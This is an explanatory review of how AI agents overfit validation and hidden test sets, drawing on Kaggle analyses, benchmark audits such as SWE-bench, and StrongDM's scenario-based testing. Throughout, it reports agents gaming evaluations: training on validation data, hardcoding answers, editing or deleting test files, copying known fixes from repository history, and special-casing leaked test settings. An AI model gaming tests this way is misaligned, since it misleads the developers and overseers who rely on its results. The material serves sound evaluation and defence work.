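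Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled photos, using online workers' answers about which candidate photos showed a given object. In the main set, workers had picked the average photo 73% of the time, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original images. Models scored 3.2 points lower on a set where workers had picked the average photo 85% of the time, and 2.1 points higher on a set where they had picked it 93% of the time. The way the photos were selected could therefore account for the whole drop.

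This evidence can't rule out a loss from reuse that was the same for every model. Recht and colleagues point out that detecting such a loss would probably take a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old one, which they did not have.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

In Kaggle competitions, competitors submit predictions for a whole test set without knowing which examples are in its public part and which are in its private part. Kaggle shows the public score during the competition and releases the private score only at the end, so the private part serves as a final test set. Because the split is usually random, the two parts should be equally hard.

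In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In 33 of the 34 that used plain accuracy, the two scores rose together. The researchers also looked at the top 10% of submissions in the four busiest competitions, where overfitting should be worst. The scores matched closely in two of these competitions and differed by about a point in the other two, and in one of those the private score was higher.

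There were some signs of mild overfitting. Gaps between the two scores were often larger than a random split would produce, especially among the top submissions. But with 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable, and many submissions were too similar to count as independent evidence.

The five competitions with much larger gaps all had unusual test sets. One did not split its data randomly. Another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people, which is similar to testing invoice software on hidden invoices from only a few suppliers. The other three had a public or private part with only 90, 100 or 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, although they say a reliable recommendation would need broader research. Small test sets can produce large gaps by chance, so these cases don't show that small sets led to more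 overfitting.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the platform, similarly found that public and private scores generally moved together, but with considerable variation.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Recht and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the lack of overfitting. Researchers may pay attention only to models that beat the current record, which limits feedback much as the Ladder does. Alternatively, standard training methods may produce too narrow a range of models for any to do well on one test set by luck. Their data could not distinguish between these explanations.

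Bertran, Roth and Wu tested a related explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026). They propose that successful strategies are short. To do well on a validation set without being better in general, a model needs information about that set's examples. A strategy such as "fine-tune this language model at this learning rate, in batches of 32" is too short to contain much of it.

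The counting argument gives this idea a formal limit. A *token* is a word or piece of a word. If a description has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are at most V^(B+1) possible descriptions. With n validation examples, the 95% error bound for a model built from the description and separate training data is

ε = √(((B + 1) ln V + ln 40) / 2n)

For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the bound is about 20 points. It is this loose because it allows for every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. The experiments give a better idea of how much a short description carries in practice:

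1. An *explorer* agent revises a training program for up to several hundred rounds and sees only its validation scores.
2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, another agent reads its notes and code and describes the strategy in at most 32 tokens.
3. A fresh *reproducer* agent receives the description and the training data, and trains its own model. It has no access to the validation data or the explorer's code.
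4. The researchers compare the two models' validation scores.

All the agents were Claude Opus models. The eight datasets covered tasks such as predicting income, recognizing images and modelling language.

Withholding the validation data from the reproducer is essential. The memorised compiler in SpecBench, for example, can be described very briefly as "store the output of every visible test program", but nobody could rebuild it from that description without the test programs.

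The reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the descriptions left out necessary details. A 16-token description was enough to reproduce the performance of one language-model strategy with about 30 non-standard settings. At 8 tokens, the description lost details such as the batch size, and performance fell sharply. The explorers' validation scores also stayed close to their holdout scores on all eight datasets.

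The test for a match was lenient, however, because a reproducer passed if its score was within 5% of the explorer's. In classifying text as positive or negative, reproducers given an empty description averaged 91.1% accuracy. Explorers in a related experiment reached 94.3%, so an empty description would have passed against that score. The descriptions mattered more on a task using simulated gene data, where reproducers averaged 62% without one and explorers in the related experiment reached 75%.

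In that related experiment, the explorer learned after each attempt only whether its model had beaten the best so far. It could make up to 50 attempts and set up to seven records. On all eight datasets, its holdout performance was as good as or slightly better than when it received full scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

With 5,000 validation examples, the theory also gives a useful guarantee here, a basic 95% error bound of 4.7 points at the seventh record. With 200 examples, the same rule would give a bound of about 23 points, so brief feedback would not make up for such a small validation set.

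The language model, Claude, may have been trained on parts of these public datasets, and neither experiment can limit what it learned from them. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, partly because the explorers improved gradually, but they suggest repeating the work on newly collected data.

### Agents that could see the validation data

The same agents did overfit in a stress test designed to make overfitting easy. The researchers let explorers read the validation examples and labels, and instructed them in the prompt to maximize the validation score at all costs. They also shrank the validation sets for five of the eight tasks, from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10, and added wrong labels to two.

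At 38 of 102 records, the validation metric was more than 10% better than the holdout metric. The agents had trained on the validation data, either by adding it to the training set or by fine-tuning on it afterwards. Early in a typical run, both scores rose. Once the agent began training on the validation examples, its validation score kept rising while its holdout score stalled or fell.

Reproducers given 128-token descriptions matched none of these 38 inflated scores and failed to match 6 of the other 64 records. Failure to reproduce therefore identified every serious case of overfitting and falsely flagged 9% of the other records. The setup guaranteed part of this success, because the reproducers had no validation data to train on and were instructed to ignore any advice to use it.

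The stress test shows that agents can overfit badly, but these agents did so by copying information directly from the examples. This differs from overfitting through adaptive reuse, since the explorers in the main experiments saw only scores. Some tasks also changed the access, the prompt, the size of the set and the wrong labels together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

### When the best validation score picks the wrong program

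A search can also pick the wrong program because its scores are noisy. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 22 former Kaggle competitions. Each agent wrote many candidate programs, estimated their performance on parts of the training data, and submitted the one with the best estimate. Submitting the candidate with the best test score instead would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The researchers called this systematic overfitting.

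But picking by test score would improve the test result even if nothing had overfitted. When many candidates are about equally good, the one with the best test score has usually been lucky on the test set. Noise in the validation scores also leads to worse choices of candidate.

Suppose one program is right on 80% of all cases and another on 81%. If each runs on its own random sample of 1,000 cases, the worse program will get the higher score about 28% of the time. If both run on the same 1,000 cases, and on 5% of those one program is right and the other wrong, that falls to about 7%. These ranking errors are not overfitting, because nobody has tuned either program to the cases.

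Bugs in the scoring code can do more damage. In one competition, agents had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. One agent's program stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect numbers. The function then returned an error of exactly zero, whatever the program predicted. A search that ranked programs by this score would keep this one as its best candidate indefinitely.

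### Separating noise from overfitting in AIRA2

That bug comes from Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, a study by some of the same researchers. They built a new agent system, AIRA2, and changed how it evaluated candidates. Their method, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, has three parts:

- *A fixed split.* The system divides the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final program. Every candidate faces the same split.
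- *Outside scoring.* A separate program calculates the scores. The agents see their scores on the search set, but not its labels.
- *Separate selection.* The final choice depends on the last 10% of the data, which plays no part in the search.

The researchers ran AIRA2 on 30 Kaggle competitions with and without this method. Without it, agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. The table gives the average percentile rank, which is roughly the share of human competitors the agent beat.

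| Hours of search | With the method | Without it | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours. By either measure, the method helped a great deal, even though it withheld 20% of the labelled data from training. The runs without it seem to have stopped improving. The researchers say these runs got worse over time, but the fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is far smaller than the uncertainty of about 4 points in each figure.

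To look for overfitting, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the final program. One used the search set, whose scores had guided the agents for up to 72 hours, and the other used the untouched selection set. If the agents had overfitted the search set, choosing by search scores should have produced clearly worse programs. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising with both methods.

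Choosing by test score would still have gained about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. That gain includes noise in the selection set, luck on the test set, and any overfitting that led to a poor final choice. So the evaluation procedure accounted for roughly 13 to 20 points, and overfitting in the final choice accounted for part of the remaining 4.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise caused most of what earlier work had called overfitting. Their experiment supports the slightly broader conclusion that the benefit came mainly from the fixed split and outside scoring, since separate selection made little difference. But the researchers didn't test those two separately, so the results can't show how much of the damage came from noisy splits and how much from faulty self-reported scores. The results also can't be subtracted from the earlier 9 to 13 points,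 which were based on medals in a different set of competitions.

Comparing the two selection methods could also miss overfitting that affected every candidate. If the search had kept only programs that happened to suit the search set, both methods would have chosen from the same poor candidates. Test performance rose steadily, so severe overfitting of this kind is unlikely, but milder overfitting could have slowed progress.

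Hiding labels does not help if the agent can find them elsewhere. On a separate set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11. The researchers then read the code and found problems in five of those 11 results. In a task on financial questions, the agent had downloaded the answers from a public repository and built a lookup table from them, which gave it a perfect score.

### Gaps under different search strategies

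An agent's search strategy might also affect how much it overfits. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six strategies on 18 machine-learning research tasks. All used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and a budget of 100 experiments per run, with three runs per task. The agents saw only validation scores, and the researchers tested the program with the best validation score.

In the table, 100 points equals the full range of the task's measure, such as accuracy from 0% to 100%.

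| Strategy | Average validation-test gap | Average test improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 (tree search) | 2.5 | 19.3 |
| AIDE (tree search) | 2.7 | 17.8 |
| Autoresearch (keeps only improvements) | 3.3 | 19.2 |
| AI Scientist v1 (separate lines of work) | 3.6 | 13.2 |
| AIRA (a more elaborate tree search) | 4.0 | 13.2 |
| OpenEvolve (evolves a population of programs) | 4.5 | 15.1 |

The gaps were small compared with the improvements, so most of the validation gains probably carried over to the holdout tests. Autoresearch, the simplest strategy, improved almost as much as the best one, but its gap was only the third smallest, so a simple search procedure does not guarantee a small gap. This is consistent with the work on short descriptions, because the complexity of a search does not determine the complexity of the program it produces.

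The differences between strategies are weak evidence about overfitting. Zou and colleagues measured the size of each gap but ignored its direction, so a program that did better on the test set than on the validation set also counted toward the average. Noise alone would produce a gap by this measure. The link between a run's gap and its final performance was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Every strategy had the same number of experiments, so the study doesn't show whether more reuse would have widened the gaps.

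### Which protections the evidence supports

Of the protections in these studies, fixed data and outside scoring have the clearest experimental support, because AIRA2 did much worse without them. But they mainly protect against noise and broken scores, and there was little sign of overfitting for them to prevent.

When a validation set is a random sample, it follows mathematically that making it larger helps prevent overfitting. The evidence that size prevented overfitting in practice is weaker, because it comes from a comparison of Kaggle competitions that also differed in other ways, and none of the experiments covered here varied size alone.

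Limited feedback also has a mathematical guarantee. In the one-bit experiment, it did not hurt the agents' performance. But agents that received full scores did not overfit either, so the experiment could not show that hiding the scores prevented overfitting. Showing that would require a task on which full scores do lead to overfitting.

Some evidence suggests that simplicity helps strategies generalize. Strategies that carried over to new data usually had short descriptions, and inflated scores disappeared when the strategies were compressed. But the researchers did not make some strategies longer while keeping everything else fixed, so simplicity may accompany good generalization without causing it.

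These results may apply less well to ordinary software. Most of the validation sets in the compression experiments had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the models had to learn from separate training data. The invoice program may have only 200 hidden fixtures, and a coding agent can write a special rule for any date format it learns about. A team could still use the reproduction test by asking a fresh agent to rebuild a revision from the specification and a short description, without the visible tests. If the gain disappeared, the team would have a reason to look for overfitting but not proof of it, because some useful programs need many detailed rules that don't fit into 32 tokens.

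## Checks of the holdout itself: wrong, narrow and leaked tests

Every comparison between versions relies on the hidden tests giving correct verdicts, and often some of them don't. A holdout can reject correct work, which is a *false alarm*, or pass faulty work, which is a *miss*. False alarms usually come from tests with a wrong expected result or an unnecessary requirement. Misses come from tests that check too little, and from leaks that let the reviser find the tests or their answers.

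A wrong test does not always spoil a before-and-after comparison. Suppose 10 of the invoice program's 200 hidden fixtures expect the wrong date. If both versions fail all 10, each score is 5 points too low, but the difference between the scores is still right. The comparison goes wrong when a fixture expects a mistake that the old version made, because a correct repair then counts as a breakage. A gate that forbids any fall on the holdout may reject that repair. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found three tasks whose regression tests required the old, mistaken behaviour.

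### Hidden tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified supplied the hidden tests for several of the repair and harness experiments above. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

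- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that a correct solution did not need. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. A correct program that used another name failed before any test could run.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that repaired three.
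- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. The audit skipped the problems that o3 reliably passed, where narrow tests would be most likely to go unnoticed, so it was much better suited to finding false alarms than misses.

OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, the newer benchmark it had recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, while engineers, in a separate review, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review.

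Testers can easily blame the program for a fault in the test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, found 28 defects in its own hidden checks. Of these, 24 caused the checks to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

### Hidden tests that pass bad work

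In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for faults that the official tests had missed in five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They started with 4,487 runs that had passed all the official tests. For each run, an AI agent compared the program with the written task and wrote new tests for requirements that the program seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the original program failed it and the reference solution passed it. A second agent then rejected any test that checked something the task did not ask for.

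In 1,545 of the runs (34.4%), the program failed at least one valid new test. Counting these runs as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one case, the official test checked only that a compressed file had become smaller, so a program passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable. Other programs overlooked a case that the task implied.

The method can only lower a score, because it never re-examines runs that failed the official tests. Some of those runs were probably correct and wrongly failed, so 33.2% is not a corrected success rate. The result also depends on the second agent's judgement of what each task required.

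### Both errors in one test suite

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, found both false alarms and misses in the same hidden tests. Their 19 tasks came from LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. In each task, an agent had to add a rule that replaces a short sequence of instructions with a more efficient equivalent. Four models each tried every task three times. The hidden regression tests came from the human developers' solutions and compared the text of the compiler's output with the text the human version produced.

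The researchers then evaluated the patches on 18,673 variants of the 270 original test programs, generated by making small changes such as replacing a constant or an operator. For each variant, a formal verifier checked that the optimised code still did the same thing, and a cost model estimated how fast it would run.

One task involved adding up copies of a single value. For eight copies of a one-bit value, the answer is always 0, and several agents' patches made the compiler output 0 directly. The human patch made it output a longer calculation with the same result, and the hidden tests accepted only the text of that calculation. In seven of the 12 runs on this task, the agent's patch was correct and at least as efficient as the human one on every variant, but only one of the 12 passed the hidden tests. LLVM's developers later accepted an improvement that Xu and colleagues submitted based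 on this case.

The hidden tests had the opposite problem on a task about merging two comparisons. All three of Claude Sonnet 4.6's patches passed, but each did worse than the human patch on some variants. In one variant, the program already needed one of the comparisons for another purpose, and the patch computed it a second time. The original tests did not include this case.

These errors can cancel out in the totals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the hidden tests in 14 of its 57 runs, and it also matched the human patches on every variant in 14 runs. But the task-by-task results show that at least three runs passed the hidden tests without matching the human patches on every variant, and at least three did the reverse. A team that compared only the two totals would have concluded that the hidden tests were accurate.

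The second evaluation is also limited, because its costs are estimates for one family of processors and its variants are artificial programs that may be rare in practice.

### Withheld tests compared with model judges

A tester may want a holdout to detect reward hacking as well as faults. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) used *EvilGenie*, their benchmark first released in November 2025, to compare withheld tests with other ways of detecting reward hacking. They withheld a random 30% of the tests for each of 154 hard programming-contest problems, up to ten tests per problem, without telling the agents. The agents could read, edit and run everything else in the folder, including the visible tests and the script that ran them.

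Three agents took part: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. On the other 145, the agents produced 276 programs that passed every visible test. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Kind of program | Passed hidden tests | Failed a hidden test |
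|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 |
| Answers to visible tests written into the program | 0 | 2 |
| Shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Agent edited or deleted test files | 6 | 0 |

The hidden tests caught five of the eight programs in the middle two rows. They also flagged four honest attempts, which were too slow or overlooked an unusual case. Those four programs didn't work properly, so flagging them was a false alarm only if the purpose is to find reward hacking. The tests could not detect the six runs in the last row, because those runs produced correct programs.

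Gabor and colleagues also gave each problem statement and finished program to language models acting as judges. Among the programs written by Codex and Claude, the GPT-5 judge missed two of the 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other programs. Both misses were on ambiguous problems. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 caught every case and wrongly flagged one program. Two other judges, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model, made no errors on those problems.

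The judges had an advantage because they could read the code. A list of stored answers is easy to recognise in a short program, even if the program also contains a genuine attempt. The withheld tests could reveal a shortcut only if one of them used an input on which it failed. If a program fails on a share q of possible test inputs, the chance that k randomly chosen hidden tests all miss the fault is

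(1 − q)^k

If a program fails on 5% of inputs, ten hidden tests would miss the fault 60% of the time. The hidden tests also came from the same pool as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. In the three missed cases, Claude's shortcut gave the right answer on nearly every test in a poorly chosen set.

This evidence for judges is thin, however. The perfect detection rate on the unambiguous problems is based on only four programs into which Codex and Claude wrote stored answers. People reviewed only the programs that an automatic method had flagged and a few others, so there may be cases that every method missed. Judges will probably also do worse on larger projects. Gabor and colleagues note that Zhong and colleagues' judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

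A judge's verdict can show that an agent took a shortcut, but finding out whether the new version works better than the old one requires a before-and-after comparison.

### Leaks through training data

A language model may have been trained on a test's answer before the revision loop begins. In its study of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem and check what they had memorized. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks were affected.

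Over-strict tests helped expose the leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of these, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Tests that rejected correct solutions had lowered models' scores, while memory of the answers had raised them.

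When a team revises only the harness around a model, such memories can raise the score both before and after the change. They would leave fewer tasks on which a real gain could appear, though they would not necessarily produce a false one.

### Leaks through repository history and the web

An agent can also look up an answer while it works. Benchmarks built from old public bugs are especially exposed, because the fix is already online and may be in the agent's copy of the repository. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured this at Cursor, a coding tool company. A model reviewed the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro without being told which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

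Jain then removed the repository's history before each run and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Model | Normal access | Restricted access | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
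| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

The drops in score are much smaller than the share of retrieved fixes. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were retrieved, it retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points. The model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Jain adds that the results depend on the prompt, and that SWE-bench has since removed the later history from its own copies of the repositories.

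Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after it too found that some models had copied fixes from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A company's private program has no public fix, but its repository may still contain old copies of the hidden tests or a finished fix on another branch.

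### Leaks through predictable test settings

A reviser can sometimes guess what a hidden test will contain. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (August 2026) studied this with GPU kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. Three models revised the kernels for 10 to 15 rounds, and a simple rule kept each new version only if it scored better on a few visible settings, such as particular input sizes. The researcher then measured each final kernel's speed on a hidden setting.

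In 53 runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the visible settings. In 16 of these, or 30%, the gain did not carry over to the hidden setting:

| Reason | Runs |
|---|---|
| The kernel was tuned for the visible settings and neglected others | 9 |
| Code that the visible settings never ran gave wrong results | 2 |
| The method suited the sizes or patterns of the visible data | 3 |
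| The improvement was real, but the hidden setting left no room for more speed | 2 |

The last two runs are false alarms. In one of the other 14, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel that was 8.1 times as fast as the original on the visible settings but 10% slower on the hidden one. Eight of the nine kernels in the first row gave correct results on the hidden setting but were slower than the original, so a correctness check alone would have missed them, as in the LLVM study.

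Three of the 12 cryptographic task descriptions named the hidden setting by mistake, and four of the final kernels contained special code for it. These kernels passed the hidden test with large gains, which count as successes in the 30% figure.

To test the effect of this leak, the researcher reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure. All four special paths that depended on the disclosure disappeared when it was removed. But the number of kernels that passed the hidden test barely changed, from seven of nine with the disclosure to eight of nine without it. The clearest harm was on one task where GPT-5.5's speed on the hidden setting fell from 2.3 times the original to 0.68 times. Each model ran each task only once per condition, so chance could explain part of that change.

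The paper also models leakage with the same counting argument used to bound what accept-or-reject replies can reveal. With three visible settings and ten rounds of one-bit replies, the 95% error bound is wider than the range of scores. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that range would take about 530 visible settings, or about 67,000 if the loop returns detailed speeds, as the actual loop did. The visible score therefore gave no guarantee about other settings, and the hidden test was the only useful measurement.

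Keeping a setting secret is not enough if it comes from a short public list, because a program can include special code for every item. Suppose a program names at most L settings for special treatment, and this changes its score on each by at most σ. If the tester draws N settings at random and no setting has a probability above μ, the average false gain is at most

2σL√(μ/N)

μ is large when the list is short and tiny when the choice is among 100,000 roughly equal possibilities. In two tasks, hidden grid sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed kernels with special code for certain powers of two. This guarantee covers only programs that name particular settings, so it does not cover the three kernels that relied on the sizes or patterns of the visible data. Data with a different distribution can expose that kind of overfitting.

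The 30% rate is specific to these tasks, to one type of chip and to one run for each pairing of task and model. An AI auditor assigned the reasons for failure. A second auditor agreed on the exact reason in 15 of 21 cases, and in 18 of the 21 on whether the kernel had exploited the tests.

### Repairing and replacing a holdout

Running a reference solution on every hidden test is an easy way to find wrong expected results, and Yao and colleagues required it for each new test. This check cannot detect overly strict tests, because the reference solution has the incidental details those tests require. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified came from the same changes as the reference fixes.

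A tester can find more of these faults by running a second correct solution built in a different way. In one example from *VerifierBench* (2026), two agents each wrote a checker for the same repair. Both checkers passed the agents' own tests and rejected all ten bad repairs in the hidden evaluation. One also accepted all four correct repairs, but the other rejected all four because they changed a part of the code where it did not allow changes.

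Tests written independently of the program avoid copying its mistakes and accidental choices. The test writer should work from the specification and use the reference solution only to check the finished tests. Yao and colleagues explain that a reference solution always does more than the task requires, so tests based on its behaviour alone will penalise harmless differences. They cite an earlier study that reviewed patches that differed from reference solutions and could confirm only 28.6% of them as incorrect.

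New fixtures can reduce the number of faults that tests miss. In the LLVM study, generated variants exposed performance losses that the original tests did not. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* turned confirmed examples of failure into 493 tests, which rejected 264 of 484 bad patches that had passed the existing tests. The new tests might reject a smaller share of new bad patches, since they came from faults already found. The researchers removed any test that rejected a patch that wasn't clearly wrong, and a review of 30 remaining rejections found no errors. They could not add tests for 81 tasks, usually because the reference was the only correct patch they had to check the tests against.

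Isolation has the most direct evidence, from Jain's measurements. A team can give the agent a copy of the program without its history, keep the hidden tests on a separate machine, and allow only the network access that the work needs. It should also remove descriptions of the hidden cases from the agent's instructions. Reading the agent's logs helps confirm that the isolation worked. Xu and colleagues read them to check that no agent had found the human solutions.

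A team needs new tests once its holdout has leaked or become a weaker check through repeated use, but none of these studies shows how often to replace them. The new tests need their own audit, since problems were found in SWE-Bench Pro within five months of OpenAI recommending it. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that testers should publish an audit trail with every score, including known faults and checks for leaks. OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so other testers cannot simply remove the faulty tasks.

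After replacing or correcting fixtures, the team should rerun the old version of the program, so that both versions face the same holdout.

A second kind of check can find faults that more tests of the same kind would miss. Judges found shortcuts that passed EvilGenie's hidden tests, and a code audit found the library that was unused despite a perfect test score. Inspecting code can also miss faults. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, a simple text search found every kernel with code written explicitly for known settings. It could not have found a kernel that ran at a third of the original speed on the hidden setting, because that kernel had no such code.

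*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, recommends recording how many incorrect patches a check detects, how many correct ones it keeps, how many cases remain unresolved, and what resources it uses. One rate is not enough, because in Lu and colleagues' results the tests that rejected the most wrong patches also rejected half of the correct ones.

A software team can estimate both error rates by running its holdout on programs it already knows to be correct or faulty. For the invoice program, these could be several correct versions written in different ways and several with deliberate faults. A small trial mainly detects high error rates. If the holdout accepts all ten correct versions, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With 60 correct versions and no false alarms, that limit falls to about 5%.

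## Reports from teams that build software with agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from research studies, but teams that build software with agents have also published accounts of their work. StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, described replacing code review with hidden user scenarios. Anthropic released a compiler written by its agents, and outsiders tested it on programs the agents had not worked with.

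### StrongDM's software factory

In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), describes an AI team that started in July 2025 with three people and a rule that humans must not write code and another that they must not review it. People supply specifications and user scenarios, and agents write the code, run the checks and keep revising. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a machine-learning model, which people judge by the model's behavior rather than by reading them.

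Ordinary tests soon proved too weak for this because agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, which can pass a narrow test without doing anything useful. An agent could also rewrite a test stored in the codebase to match faulty code. The team turned to *scenarios*, each of which describes a user's task from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase, and McCarthy likens them to a holdout.

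The team's software works with services such as Okta, which manages logins, and Slack. Running thousands of trials against the real services would be slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, so agents built imitations of six of them, which the team calls digital twins. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the twins.

The programmer and writer Simon Willison saw a demonstration in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the scenarios to an outside quality-assurance team. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, he added that the method belonged to StrongDM's AI lab and that the company did not yet build its core product this way.

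### From fixtures to satisfaction

A fixture for an access program might send one request and expect one exact reply, while a scenario might say that a new employee needs to join two Slack channels and open a shared folder. The software can complete this task differently on each run, especially if it contains a language model, so more than one output can be correct. A model reviews each run and judges whether the user would probably be satisfied. StrongDM's *satisfaction* score is the share of runs, across all scenarios, that pass.

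Suppose a team runs 40 scenarios five times each, and the judge approves 180 of the 200 runs, so satisfaction is 90%. The score would be the same whether the 20 failures came from four scenarios that failed every time, which suggests missing features, or from 20 scenarios that each failed once, which suggests unreliable software.

The judge's mistakes also affect the score. If t is the true share of satisfactory runs, r the share of good runs that the judge rejects and a the share of bad runs that it accepts, the measured satisfaction is

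(1 − r)t + a(1 − t)

If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of successes (r) and wrongly accepts 20% of failures (a), a true rise in satisfaction from 80% to 90% is measured as a rise from 80% to 87.5%. The comparison understates the gain but gets its direction right, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates could change if a revision replaces obvious failures with subtle ones. If a rises from 20% to 60%, measured satisfaction rises from 80% to 88% even though no more users get what they need.

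### What StrongDM discloses about its holdout

McCarthy says the scenarios are "often" outside the codebase. Willison says without qualification that the coding agents cannot see where the scenarios are stored. Neither explains what the agents learn from the results.

Agents probably learn something about the holdout scenarios through repeated runs. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes feeding a sample of the output back into the inputs, and adds: "The loop runs until the holdout scenarios pass (and stay passing)". StrongDM therefore uses the scenarios repeatedly on the same program, and their results determine when the work stops. Willison describes simulated testers running them constantly while the software was being built. StrongDM does not say whether the team ever replaces scenarios or, if it does, how many times a typical one runs first.

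The effect of this reuse depends on how much the agents learn about failures, a detail that is missing. If they learn only that they must continue, every version before the last gets the same reply. The versions are then effectively fixed in advance, and the possible error grows only slowly with the number of rounds. But if the agents read which scenarios failed and why, the scenarios are visible tests, wherever the team stores them.

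A loop that stops only when the scenarios pass also produces a high final score by design. An independent estimate would need a final test set that the loop doesn't use, and McCarthy does not mention one.

McCarthy publishes no before-and-after figures, no satisfaction score for any product and no count of revisions that the scenarios rejected. The account also does not describe any fault that a scenario caught and an ordinary test missed. The team adopted scenarios because of the `return true` shortcut, but McCarthy does not report how often such shortcuts occurred afterwards. Readers in the Hacker News discussion *Software factories and the agentic moment* complained about the lack of quantitative evidence. One also found that StrongDM had squashed the revision history of a database whose code it released, so outsiders cannot test the intermediate versions.

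### Shared blind spots

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), published two days after McCarthy's account, mainly objects that the same kind of technology writes the software and judges it. A human tester is useful partly because they make different assumptions from the programmer. When one model does both jobs, the assumptions become more alike, and more varied tests cannot fully remove the risk that the model misses the same fault in both roles. The post adds that no industry standard defines a high enough satisfaction score.

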